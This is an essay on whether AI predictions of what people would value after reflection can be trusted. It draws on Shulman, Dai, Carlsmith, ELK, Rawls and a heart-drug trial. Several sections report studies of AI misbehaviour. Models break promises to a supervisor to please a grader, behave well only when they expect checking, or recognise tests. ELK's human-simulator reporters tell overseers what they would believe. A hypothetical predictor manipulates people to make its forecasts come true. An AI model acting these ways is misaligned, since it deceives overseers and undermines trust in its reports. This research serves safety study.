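A defender of track records can reply that this is true of all learning from experience. People can always invent a rival hypothesis that fits every past observation but fails tomorrow, and they sensibly ignore most of these as far-fetched. But a shortcut isn't far-fetched, since Centaur seems to have relied on one.

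A better reply is to test the model on cases unlike those it has already passed. If it succeeded with weekend discussions in Texas, researchers could try it on a month of discussion in Kenya, about a subject no pollster has covered. A shortcut that worked for the first polls would probably fail some of these tests, so a long run of successes would make the first fraction much larger than 1. Such a record of success on unfamiliar cases would be better evidence than a record on familiar ones. Still, the longest reflection anyone can observe lasts a few years or decades. Extending the predictions to a thousand years would be a much bigger step than any the model had passed, and over that time people might start to use arguments that nobody has yet thought of.

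### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman's plan is meant to extend trust beyond the cases a track record covers by testing ways of reasoning instead of particular answers. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would first train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for how to reason. One AI might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases and another to intuitions about general principles. They might also differ in how strongly they prefer simple theories to theories that fit the data closely, or in how they generalize from observable matters to unobservable ones.

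The developers would then compare the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences, forecasting and perhaps other fields. They would put the uncheckable questions to whichever AIs did best, and believe the answers. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of several winners, so that the future doesn't depend on the quirks of one constitution.

The plan relies on more than outcomes, because the developers would have chosen the constitutions and would know something about how each AI was supposed to reason. They would still have to find out whether the AIs reasoned that way.

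Bentham's Bulldog raises the main objection, which is that good reasoning about checkable questions may differ from good reasoning about uncheckable ones. Success in science might depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions. An AI without those intuitions could reason flawlessly to the wrong conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the plan is about as close as anyone can get to the right answers, and that if it failed, it would be hard to see what else could assure us of them. Training might also improve the intuitions. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, a mistake a superintelligence presumably wouldn't make.

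The first reply shows at most that the plan is better than its rivals, and the best available method may still be too unreliable to trust. The second works for faults that also cause mistakes on checkable questions, such as neglect of scale, which causes mistakes in forecasting. A bias that affected only moral judgments would not lower an AI's score in mathematics or physics, so the ranking couldn't remove it.

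Intuitions pose a further problem when an AI predicts people's values. What people would endorse after reflection depends on their starting points, not the AI's, but an AI that reasons very well might still report the conclusions it would reach itself. The models that Fulay and colleagues tested similarly moved votes towards their own defaults.

A commenter on the Forethought post asked why anyone must rely on extrapolation from checkable fields. The commenter suggested that people could also use careful reasoning to adjust for differences between fields, and could ask whether the AIs' rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog proposed adding uncheckable questions whose answers people are confident about. The commenter thought this was better, but said it left open how people should decide which answers count as right.

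Another comment concerned Bentham's Bulldog's defense of the whole enterprise by analogy with stars, which we know continue to exist after they leave the observable universe, although nobody can check. The commenter pointed out that this confidence comes from physics. We know that such stars disappear from view because they recede too fast for their light to reach us, and nothing in that process would destroy a star. With an equally well-tested theory of reflection, we could say whether a model's method would continue to work beyond the last observable case, but we would then be relying on the theory as well as the track record.

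### Does philosophy use the methods of science?

Shulman's plan is more promising if philosophy resembles the fields in the test. The resemblance also matters for predicting values, because a model can hardly predict where people's thinking would lead unless it follows the arguments they would find.

Wei Dai thinks philosophy is a special case. We have fairly good explicit accounts of how mathematics and science work, and even rough formal models. Mathematicians can derive most of their theorems from the axioms of set theory. For science, we have Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more initial weight. We have nothing comparable for philosophy, and its methods look different, at least on the surface. Dai would therefore be suspicious if the AI methods that work for science happened to work equally well for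 philosophy.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds the opposite view, that philosophy is a science, although not a natural one, just as mathematics is a science without laboratories. He thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. He defends this view mostly by taking the supposed differences one at a time and arguing that each is either insubstantial or based on a mistaken picture of philosophy or science. People who agree with him are more optimistic that progress in AI science will bring progress in AI philosophy.

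Critics answer that even if we call philosophy a science, AI may not be able to learn it the way it learns other sciences. If AIs came to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, their plans would soon fail and reveal the error, but adopting a terrible moral view might not cause any such failure.

This is a stronger point than the lack of a formal theory, since people did good science for centuries before anyone formalized induction. It partly applies to mathematics too, but there a proof checker can serve the purpose that experiments serve in other fields.

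Dai also doubts that AIs could avoid the problem by predicting what their users would say after long thought. The AIs may be unable to predict accurately over a long enough period by the time they have to make important decisions, and the users may not be very good at philosophy themselves.

### AI's record on checkable questions

If Shulman's test were held today, the leading models would do very well. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Some of this work was highly original. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation, uses a completely new construction. So it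 is no longer plausible that models can only repeat arguments people have already made.

The best models forecast about as well as the best people. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

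In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a model's results in mathematics are a poor guide to how good it is at philosophy. Shulman's plan could still work, because it needs only the ranking of AIs to carry over from one to the other. The AI that is best at mathematics might also be the best at philosophy, even if all of them were much worse at philosophy. But a growing gap suggests that developers are improving skills that help with checkable tasks but not open-ended ones, and those skills would also determine which AI does best on the test.

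### Predicting the checker

A computer can check answers in mathematics, but when people do the checking, a model can score well by predicting what they will accept. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI protects the diamond with plans too complicated for people to follow, and a prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the screen looks normal. To predict that image, the model must represent the tampering somewhere. The developers therefore train a "reporter", an added part of the network, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

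People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two different reporters would answer all of these correctly. The *direct translator* puts into words what the prediction model has computed about the diamond. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is also when people most need the truth. If the training labels contain any human mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies them.

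Harder training cases don't necessarily help. The developers could have someone tamper with the vault in ways that observers miss and then supply the correct labels. Suppose the tamperer thinks of a hundred flaws in the camera software and exploits one of them. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would fail, because that observer might not think of the flaw, but a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred would pass. If AI assistants taught the labellers new science, a reporter could simulate the better-educated labellers. It would still fail when the tampering relied on something that even they didn't understand.

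Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, rejecting a solution if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. Their argument therefore doesn't show that real training produces human simulators. The problem also doesn't require a model whose goal is to please people. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a LessWrong post, describes the human simulator as one example of a reporter that learns to answer human-level questions through its own reasoning instead of using the prediction model, and so fails on harder ones.

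For a deliberative weekend, simulating people is the right method, because the prediction is about what those people will say. Human ratings are a problem when developers use them to train a model on questions about deep idealization. The raters can't know what humanity would believe after a thousand years, so they will prefer answers that sound sensible now. Like Yudkowsky's Last Judge, they might also reject a correct answer because it shocked them. The model would therefore learn to predict which answers raters approve of, rather than what people would believe after reflection.

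Bentham's Bulldog's other proposal, an "escalating ladder", is exposed to this problem. Philosophers would train AIs somewhat better than themselves, those AIs would train still better ones, and so on. This works only if each level can recognize philosophy that is better than its own. People can often do this, but not always. For example, confirming that a chess move is the best one can be as hard as finding it.

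### Models that side with their graders

There is now experimental evidence that training can make models try to satisfy whoever scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The researchers further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the two preferences were swapped.

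Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a late version of o3, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task broke the promise 87 percent of the time, while the copy that had learned that it rewards honesty did so 9 percent of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across fourteen coding tests, the late versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences about programming style more than the early ones did.

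Alexander Meinke, one of the researchers, distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from *reward-hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend. In one example from *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), a model could make its program pass a test by cheating but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as intended, so its record is perfect, but it does so because it expects someone to check.

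Training models on more kinds of questions could make the problem worse, though testing them on more kinds seems the obvious remedy. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy, because every training task has a grader, whereas a trick that helps only with geometry is useless for writing code.

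A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), shows how even a useless trait can spread. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, which ignores changes during copying, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is how strongly an individual shows a trait, $w$ is its number of offspring, and the bars mean averages. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in successful individuals, whether or not it causes their success. In the paper's toy experiment, the grader rewarded only the quality of an action, and the researchers varied how strongly a separate trait correlated with quality. The equation matched the trait's rise or fall very well, but a trait that no action displayed at the start could not spread. By the same logic, training on correct predictions could strengthen a shallow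 trait that correlates with correctness but doesn't contribute to it.

These results don't show that models will end up seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post with a simpler model, also suggests that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, but a commenter objected that arithmetic carries over between tasks too. Many of the reasoning skills that a good predictor needs also carry over, so varied training should favour them as well, and the outcome depends on which strategy a model can learn more easily. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result during a course, using versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Neither the o3 experiment nor the Olmo one involved predictions about values.

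### Would held-out questions help?

The standard safeguard is to test a model on questions its developers kept out of its training, such as the result of a later deliberative poll. This would rule out memorized answers and count against shortcuts that fit only the old questions.

But testing a model on a new poll wouldn't reveal reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model will try to predict the poll accurately, because accuracy earns a high score. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model and one that pursues the intended goal can behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They may behave differently when there is no grader. When asked what people would value after a thousand years of reflection, a reward-seeking model has no correct answer to aim for, and may give whatever answer its users will like.

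Testers could make it harder for a model to know when someone will check its answers. For instance, they could ask about the results of a long study that researchers have finished but not published, without telling the model that the results exist. This would be a useful test, although models sometimes recognize tests. When Højmark and colleagues openly stated the conflicting preferences of the grader and the users, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the users. Testers also can't make a question about the next thousand years look like one that somebody will soon be able to check.

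In the o3 experiment, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader, kept the task the same, and saw its behaviour change. This gave them evidence about why the model acts as it does, which a record of successes doesn't provide.

### Telescopes and moral experts

Philosophers faced a version of this problem before language models existed. Robert Cummins, in *Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium* (1998), compares philosophical intuition to a scientific instrument. Scientists calibrate an instrument before they trust it, by comparing its readings with something they can establish in another way. People could test Galileo's telescope by looking through it at a distant tower and then walking over to the tower. Philosophers have no other way to establish the facts that their intuitions are supposed to reveal, and if they did, Cummins argues, they would no longer need the intuitions.

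Sarah McGrath argues in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that we can test a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains, but can usually test a supposed moral expert only by comparing their judgments with our own. We would then judge someone who shares our mistakes to be more reliable than an expert who avoids them.

Predictions about reflection are easier to calibrate than moral judgments, and the closest thing to an independent check is to compare them with people's views after a weekend of discussion. Cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the wrongness of slavery, are less useful, because a model can learn the accepted answer from its training text. Researchers could also train a model only on texts from before 1800 and have it predict later moral views. That would test predictions over much longer periods, but later views, like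 trends in surveys, are shaped by more than better thinking. Researchers would have to use their own present values to decide which changes were improvements.

Even a good test of a telescope on a tower doesn't show whether it works on more distant objects. In 1610, some of Galileo's critics accepted that the telescope worked on earth but thought it gave false images of the sky. More tests on towers would not have persuaded them. It helped that other astronomers saw the same moons around Jupiter through their own telescopes, and that in 1611 Johannes Kepler explained how the lenses form an image. His explanation applies equally to light from a tower and light from a planet.

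## Why would knowing how a prediction is made add anything?

Kepler's explanation of the telescope was useful because it applied to planets as well as towers. People who want to understand a model before trusting it hope for a similar account of its method, one that still holds where nobody can observe the result. Wei Dai argues that if nobody understands what doing philosophy involves, nobody can find and fix the mistakes of a machine that does it. Another argument is that knowing how two predictors work can give us evidence to distinguish them when we can't do so from their track records. The boldest argument is that the right answer to a moral question is whatever a certain kind of reflection would lead to, so a model that faithfully followed this reflection would be right by definition.

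### Black boxes and white boxes

Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013) is about an AI powerful enough to decide the long-run future of the universe. Such an AI would need answers to open questions in ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and most other areas of philosophy. Its builders could answer these questions themselves and write the answers into the AI, but they would have to anticipate every philosophical problem it might face. They could instead build a *black-box metaphilosophical AI*, which uses the minds of human philosophers to answer the questions, even though its builders don't understand what those philosophers are doing. Or they could work out what doing philosophy consists of, write it as an algorithm, and build a *white-box metaphilosophical AI*.

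A language model that learns from philosophers' writing and predicts where their thinking would lead is close to Dai's black box. His main objection is that it is hard to test or debug something you don't understand. He also expected that a black box would need superhuman abilities before it could model philosophers well enough to be useful. Builders would then learn little from testing a weak version, and a strong version would be too dangerous to test. With a white box, they could increase the computing power slowly, check that its philosophy improved, and fix mistakes while the system was still weak.

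Language models have weakened the point about superhuman abilities, because people can already test their answers to philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of PhD students. But it is unclear how much these tests reveal about more capable models. In the comments on Dai's post, a defender of black-box designs asked him to imagine working for a superintelligent alien with unfamiliar values. Dai thought he would serve the alien well while he was less capable than it. But if the alien made him smarter, he might one day decide that his model of its values was as good as the alien itself, act on the model, and cause a disaster because of a subtle error, with little warning from his earlier good service. The defender replied that each version of Dai would be only slightly smarter than the last, so an earlier version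 could probably notice such a flaw and warn the alien before a later one could exploit it.

A white box may also be impossible. Another commenter cited the Repugnant Conclusion, the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. This conclusion breaks no rule of logic, but philosophers have looked for ways around it because it conflicts with what they value. An algorithm that did philosophy their way would therefore need their values too. Its builders could write these in only if they already understood them, and an AI that learned them from people would contain a black box. Dai saw no progress towards a white box and had little hope of one.

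### Copying a process that may never finish

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) explains why training a model on what philosophers say may not be enough. Dai compares philosophy to an idealized computer that can revise its output any number of times. The computer solves a problem if it eventually settles on the correct output, but an observer can never be sure that the current output is final. Philosophers likewise keep changing their minds as new arguments appear.

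Suppose someone trains a model to copy this computer from its visible behaviour. The computer may have an internal state that never shows in its output, so the training data may be incomplete. Unless the trainer understands how the computer works, they have no good way to know whether the copy will settle on the same answers.

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing in response to past arguments, which affects what a person proposes and accepts next. A model might learn how to evaluate arguments by studying people's recorded judgments. Dai thinks the other two parts would be much harder to learn, because there are few examples of people inventing important new arguments, and the inner changes can't be observed. In the street-lamp example, a model that evaluated arguments very well would still get the century's result wrong if it never came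 up with the night nurses' argument.

One reader proposed building better and better models of philosophy, comparing them with one another and with human reasoning held back from training, and trusting them once they kept agreeing. Dai answered that the models could all fail on whole classes of philosophical problems without anyone noticing, because nobody would yet know those problems existed.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compares philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators were then very bad at. Hands were fixable because anyone can recognize a hand with six fingers, developers understand how hands work, and they can always take more photographs, but none of this is true of philosophy. Dai later noted that the hands had become much better, as one would expect from the comparison.

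A commenter objected that people would notice if AIs were bad at philosophy and would not hand power to them. The commenter also saw no reason to single out philosophy that merely looks good, since it was one case of the general problem of models learning to satisfy human evaluators. Dai replied that people can probably recover from mistakes like bad economic policies, but they might make philosophical mistakes permanent by locking in their current values.

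Dai asks for an understanding of philosophy, which is different from understanding a model. Researchers could trace every step of a network's computation and still not know whether those steps were good reasoning. Someone who only wants to predict what people would conclude needs less, because the prediction only has to match how people actually change their minds. But predictions of extrapolated values are about what people would value if they knew more and reasoned *better*, and nobody can specify those conditions without some idea of what good reasoning is.

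### What is evidence about the method worth?

The argument about evidence requires only a test on which models that use different methods tend to give different answers. It doesn't require a theory of philosophy. Some invented numbers illustrate how much such a test could add.

Suppose that models of type A, which weigh considerations as people would, answer 92 percent of checkable questions correctly, while models of type B, which use a shortcut, answer 90 percent correctly. A new model of unknown type gets 184 out of 200 right. This is exactly the average for type A, but a type B model could easily do as well. The result is only about 1.6 times as likely if the model is of type A:

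$$\frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} = \left(\frac{0.92}{0.90}\right)^{184} \left(\frac{0.08}{0.10}\right)^{16} \approx 1.6$$

Someone who initially thought the two types equally likely should now be 62 percent confident that the model is of type A.

Suppose researchers also have a test of the model's internal workings, which 80 percent of type A models and 20 percent of type B models pass. A type A model is four times as likely to pass, so a pass raises the probability that the model is type A from 62 percent to about 87 percent. The researchers would need almost 600 more checkable questions to learn as much, with the model still getting 92 percent right. If the two types were equally accurate on checkable questions, no number of those questions would be enough.

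What people want to know is whether the model's answer to a deep question is right. Suppose type A models succeed on such questions with probability 0.7 and type B models with probability 0.05. If $p$ is the probability that the model is of type A, the chance of a right answer is

$$0.7p + 0.05(1-p)$$

The table shows how this changes with the evidence.

| Evidence | Probability of type A | Chance of a right deep answer |
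|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 38% |
| 184 of 200 correct | 62% | 45% |
| The same record, and the model passes the internal test | 87% | 61% |
| The same record, and the model fails the internal test | 29% | 24% |
| The same record, and the model passes a test that 60% of type B models also pass | 68% | 49% |
| Certainty that the model is of type A | 100% | 70% |

The internal test adds much more trust than the track record here. A second, independent test as good as the first would raise trust only from 61 to 68 percent, and even perfect knowledge of the model can't raise it above 70 percent. The remaining 30 percent is doubt about what people would value after reflection, which the model can't settle. For instance, their conclusions might depend on which of two arguments someone happened to think of first, and examining the model couldn't reveal which.

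An internal test adds very little if most shortcut models also pass it, as the 49 percent figure shows, so the researchers would need to know how many do. They could deliberately train some models to use shortcuts and count how many pass, but they would have to assume that shortcuts that arise naturally look the same from the inside. The internal test therefore needs a track record of its own. This is less circular than it sounds, because researchers can check the test's results against how they built the practice models, while they have no known answers to deep questions to check predictions against.

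The benefit also depends on how badly the shortcut fails. If type B models were right about deep questions half the time, passing the test would raise trust only from 62 to 67 percent. The calculation assumes that every model is one type or the other, but a model that weighed considerations on familiar questions and used a shortcut on strange ones might pass a test with only familiar questions.

That last possibility is one of the best reasons to look inside a model. Researchers can compare answers with outcomes only on checkable questions, but they could in principle examine the computation while the model answers the question about a thousand years of reflection. If the model had switched to a shortcut, the computation would contain evidence of it, though current methods may not be able to find that evidence.

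### Moral competence and its imitations

Researchers can also learn about a model's method from its answers, if they choose the questions well. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues propose this in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). They define *moral performance* as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence* as the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. Predictors A and B differ in much the same way.

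The terms "competence" and "performance" come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often explain human performance by competence, but that a model's good answers don't show it has the understanding that would normally produce them.

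A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told his university's magazine, UAB Reporter (2026), that language models have in effect memorized the internet, including moral test questions written by experts and commentary on the answers. A model can therefore do well on a standard test by reproducing memorized answers.

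The proposed remedy is *adversarial* testing, which uses new questions that a model would probably get wrong if it were imitating or guessing what people want to hear. One example in the *Nature* paper involves artificial insemination and an odd family relationship. Moore and Gottlieb use a similar pair of cases in *Moral evaluations*, slides for a Stanford course. A man is infertile, and his father agrees to help the couple have a child. In one version, the father insists on sleeping with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's knowledge and consent. Either way, the child will be the husband's half-sibling. If a model condemns both versions as incestuous, it has probably matched the story to a familiar taboo and missed the deceit, the most important difference between them.

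Haas and colleagues also want evaluators to change many details of each question, both morally relevant and irrelevant. As UAB Reporter explains, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should therefore change its verdict when told about the party, but not when told the lie happened on a different day. Evaluators should also vary the format, since researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

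According to the paper, proof of moral competence is likely to be "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". The reasoning is that nobody can test a model on every situation it will meet, but a model that responds to the right considerations should do well in new situations where those considerations apply. This is plausible, but it is a prediction made in a roadmap paper. Researchers could test it by measuring the competence of several models with similar accuracy, then checking which did best on unfamiliar cases. May doesn't think current models are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

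Adversarial tests can provide as much evidence of competence as the internal test in the calculation. If 80 percent of competent models and 20 percent of imitators answer a set of questions well, a model's good answers multiply the odds that it is competent by four. But these tests, like the changed instructions that exposed Centaur's shortcut, work only where people already know the right answer. The clinic story works as a test because most people see at once that consent matters.

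Other researchers have started to measure competence. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticize existing evaluations for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgments. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that in too many scenarios, a writer has already picked out the details that matter. They score how well a model identifies, weighs and combines the morally relevant features, and compare the results with an ethicist's. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on a human baseline. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, evaluate the reasoning as well as the verdict. Scores for written reasoning are evidence about a model's method only if that reasoning produced the answer.

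Even a good measure of moral competence would not fully measure how well a model predicts the conclusions people would reach after reflection. A competent model ignores irrelevant considerations that influence people, so it could mispredict a real group's conclusions by reasoning better than the group does.

### When the procedure makes the answer right

The boldest argument for understanding the method uses an idea from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he discusses how fair procedures relate to fair results. When two people share a cake, equal shares are fair however they arrive at them, and having one person cut and the other choose reliably produces equal shares. A criminal trial also has a standard for the right result that doesn't depend on the procedure, because the court should convict only guilty defendants. But no procedure guarantees this, and even a properly conducted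 trial can convict an innocent person.

In gambling, by contrast, if the players bet freely and the dice are honest, the result is fair whoever ends up with the money, because there is no further fact about who ought to have won. Rawls calls this *pure procedural justice*. *Procedure-Based Substantive Equality* says the idea is persuasive because fairness transfers from the procedure to the outcome. Rawls used it to justify principles of justice. In his account, people choose these principles without knowing their position in society, and whatever they would agree on counts as just because the conditions of choice are fair.

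Someone could regard moral reflection in the same way. On this view, there is no truth about how people should treat animals beyond what they would conclude if they reflected under the right conditions. A model that carried out this reflection correctly would have the right answer, even if it seemed bizarre. Knowing how the model worked would then be necessary and sufficient for checking its answer. The size of a gambler's winnings from one throw doesn't show whether the dice were loaded, so someone has to examine the dice. Deep reflection is like a single throw because nobody can repeat it or compare the result with anything else.

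Rawls noticed a weakness in this analogy, which is that pure procedural justice requires people to actually carry out the procedure. Nobody may take a neighbour's savings on the grounds that a fair game of dice could have ended that way. Similarly, a prediction of what people would conclude, even one made by a correct method, might still be no substitute for their actually reflecting. Rawls's agreement on principles is also hypothetical, but he thought anyone could work out what the parties would choose by reasoning from their situation, which nobody can do for a thousand years of reflection.

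Reflection also lacks the agreed rules of a dice game. Before people could check whether a model had followed the procedure, they would have to decide who takes part, which arguments come first and when to stop. Small departures from the procedure matter too. In a trial, a minor irregularity may do no harm, because the court can still convict the guilty person. Under a purely procedural standard, there is no correct outcome independent of the procedure, so it is hard to say how much damage a slightly unfaithful simulation has done.

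Moral realists reject the argument at an earlier point, because they believe that some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks about them, even after ideal reflection. On this view, reflection may be the best procedure available and can still reach the wrong answer. Bentham's Bulldog's worry about wrong starting points applies to people as well as to AIs. If people started out indifferent to animal suffering, careful reflection might only make their indifference more consistent, and a model that reproduced every step of that reflection would reach the same wrong conclusion.

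Bentham's Bulldog also points out that nobody can verify the claim that moral truth consists of idealized attitudes. Anyone who trusts a model on the basis of this claim is therefore relying on a philosophical belief that no experiment can test. You can find out whether you accept the claim by imagining that reflection ended in approval of torture as entertainment, and that experts had checked every step. If you would still conclude that something had gone wrong, you are judging the result by a standard other than the procedure.

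Realists can still agree that a faithful model would correctly predict what people would come to endorse. They deny only that this settles what is right. On either view, knowing that the model follows human reflection is good evidence for its prediction. Only those who think reflection creates the moral answer would say that following it also makes the answer right.

### Carlsmith's combination of methods

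Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, would use both kinds of evidence. His *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) describes philosophy as one way people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone with firm views about experiments on humans may have to work out what those views imply for experiments on pigs. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do this, so he wants AIs to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection.

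He separates the capability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. A superintelligence would know how humans would extend their ethics to a new case, but whether it would reason that way itself is the harder problem. A good record on checkable questions shows only the capability.

Carlsmith thinks ethics is especially hard to evaluate because developers never get the feedback that they eventually get in other subjects. Developers who want to improve long-range forecasts can practise on short-range ones. In ethics they can observe which views people come to agree on, but agreement doesn't show that those views are right.

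Some of the methods he recommends improve the evaluation of outputs. Developers can train models on excellent human philosophy, preferably examples where a person has to apply a principle to a new situation in practice. They can have the best human philosophers judge work that those philosophers couldn't have produced themselves. They can then use *scalable oversight*, in which AI systems help people evaluate work that is too difficult to judge alone.

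Other methods examine the process. Transparency tools would let researchers assess how a model reasons without relying on its conclusions. Researchers could also let models reflect on their own ethical views in a contained setting and study how those views change. Carlsmith counts such behavioural experiments, like adversarial moral tests, as evidence about process, even though nobody looks inside the model. He expects AI to help with all of this.

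In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith argues that behavioural evidence can sometimes justify trust without knowledge of the inner workings. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance and Carlsmith can't read Bob's brain. Researchers can also test an AI in far more situations than they could test a person, and can repeat each test with one detail changed. But Carlsmith had a lifetime of experience with other humans before he met Bob, and nobody has comparable experience with an unfamiliar kind of AI. He also lists the opacity of AI systems among the main obstacles to predicting how they will behave in new situations.

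Another reason to want evidence about how a prediction is made is that a predictor may be able to influence the people whose reflection it predicts. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence that wants to ask people a difficult question and can foresee that they will give opposite answers depending on how it explains the matter. Such a system could make its predictions come true by choosing what to tell people. Its perfect track record would then reflect its influence over them as much as its knowledge of them. Researchers could guard against this by keeping the predictor away from the participants, but not if people rely on the same system whenever they think.

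In the comments, Dai objected that the available tools may not overcome slow, expensive human feedback and the lack of any trustworthy final standard. He thought it would probably be too late to pause if AIs became better than people at most things while remaining bad at philosophy. He doubted that human evaluations would be safe once a superhuman system optimized for them, and found the public results of scalable oversight underwhelming. He also thought that AIs might seem philosophically competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy, which is the facsimile problem again.

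Most of these objections are about evaluating outputs, so they are reasons to put more weight on process. But transparency tools can't resolve Dai's last objection, which is that human philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be reasoning badly. An AI could adopt one tradition's way of doing philosophy, which would impose that tradition on everyone else, or it could somehow reproduce the whole range, including the bad methods. Dai finds neither option acceptable. Researchers who could see how a model reasons would still have to choose whose reasoning to compare it with.

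Dai later thought of a narrow way a pause might still happen. The AIs would have to realize for themselves that they were bad at philosophy and understand why this was a reason to stop. He expects they would probably lack this understanding too, but that it might be somewhat easier to teach than philosophy.

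## How have other fields fared when predicting beyond their data?

Doctors, economists, weather forecasters and physicists also make predictions about cases unlike those in their data, and they can often find out later whether they were right. Their experience doesn't consistently favour either explanations or track records. Heart doctors trusted a plausible explanation and prescribed drugs that killed patients. But when economists predicted how people would value unfamiliar gambles, simple theories did better than methods with a better record on familiar gambles.

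### Drugs that did what they were supposed to do

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for cardiac death. Doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them and, since the drugs did reduce the beats, expected them to prevent sudden deaths.

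The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this under favourable conditions. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the researchers first gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded, then randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo. In April 1989 they stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from an irregular heartbeat, but patients taking them had 3.6 times the risk of such a death. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide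 Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of the third drug also ended early because of higher mortality, although that drug suppressed the extra beats too.

The part of the explanation that doctors could easily check was correct. The last step, from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths, was weak because it relied on a shallow correlation, that patients with more extra beats died more often. The drugs also had a harmful effect that the explanation left out. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* links the additional deaths to scars and poor blood supply in these patients' hearts.

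This supports London's view that a careful trial is usually better evidence than an explanation, but doctors then applied the trial's result too broadly as well. Both reviews of flecainide say that guidelines extended the warning to other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a comparison of 236 patients who took flecainide for rhythm problems that start above the ventricles with 154 patients at a specialist clinic. Six-year survival did not differ significantly between the groups. The comparison was small and not randomized, but it showed no sign of the large increase in deaths that the trial found.

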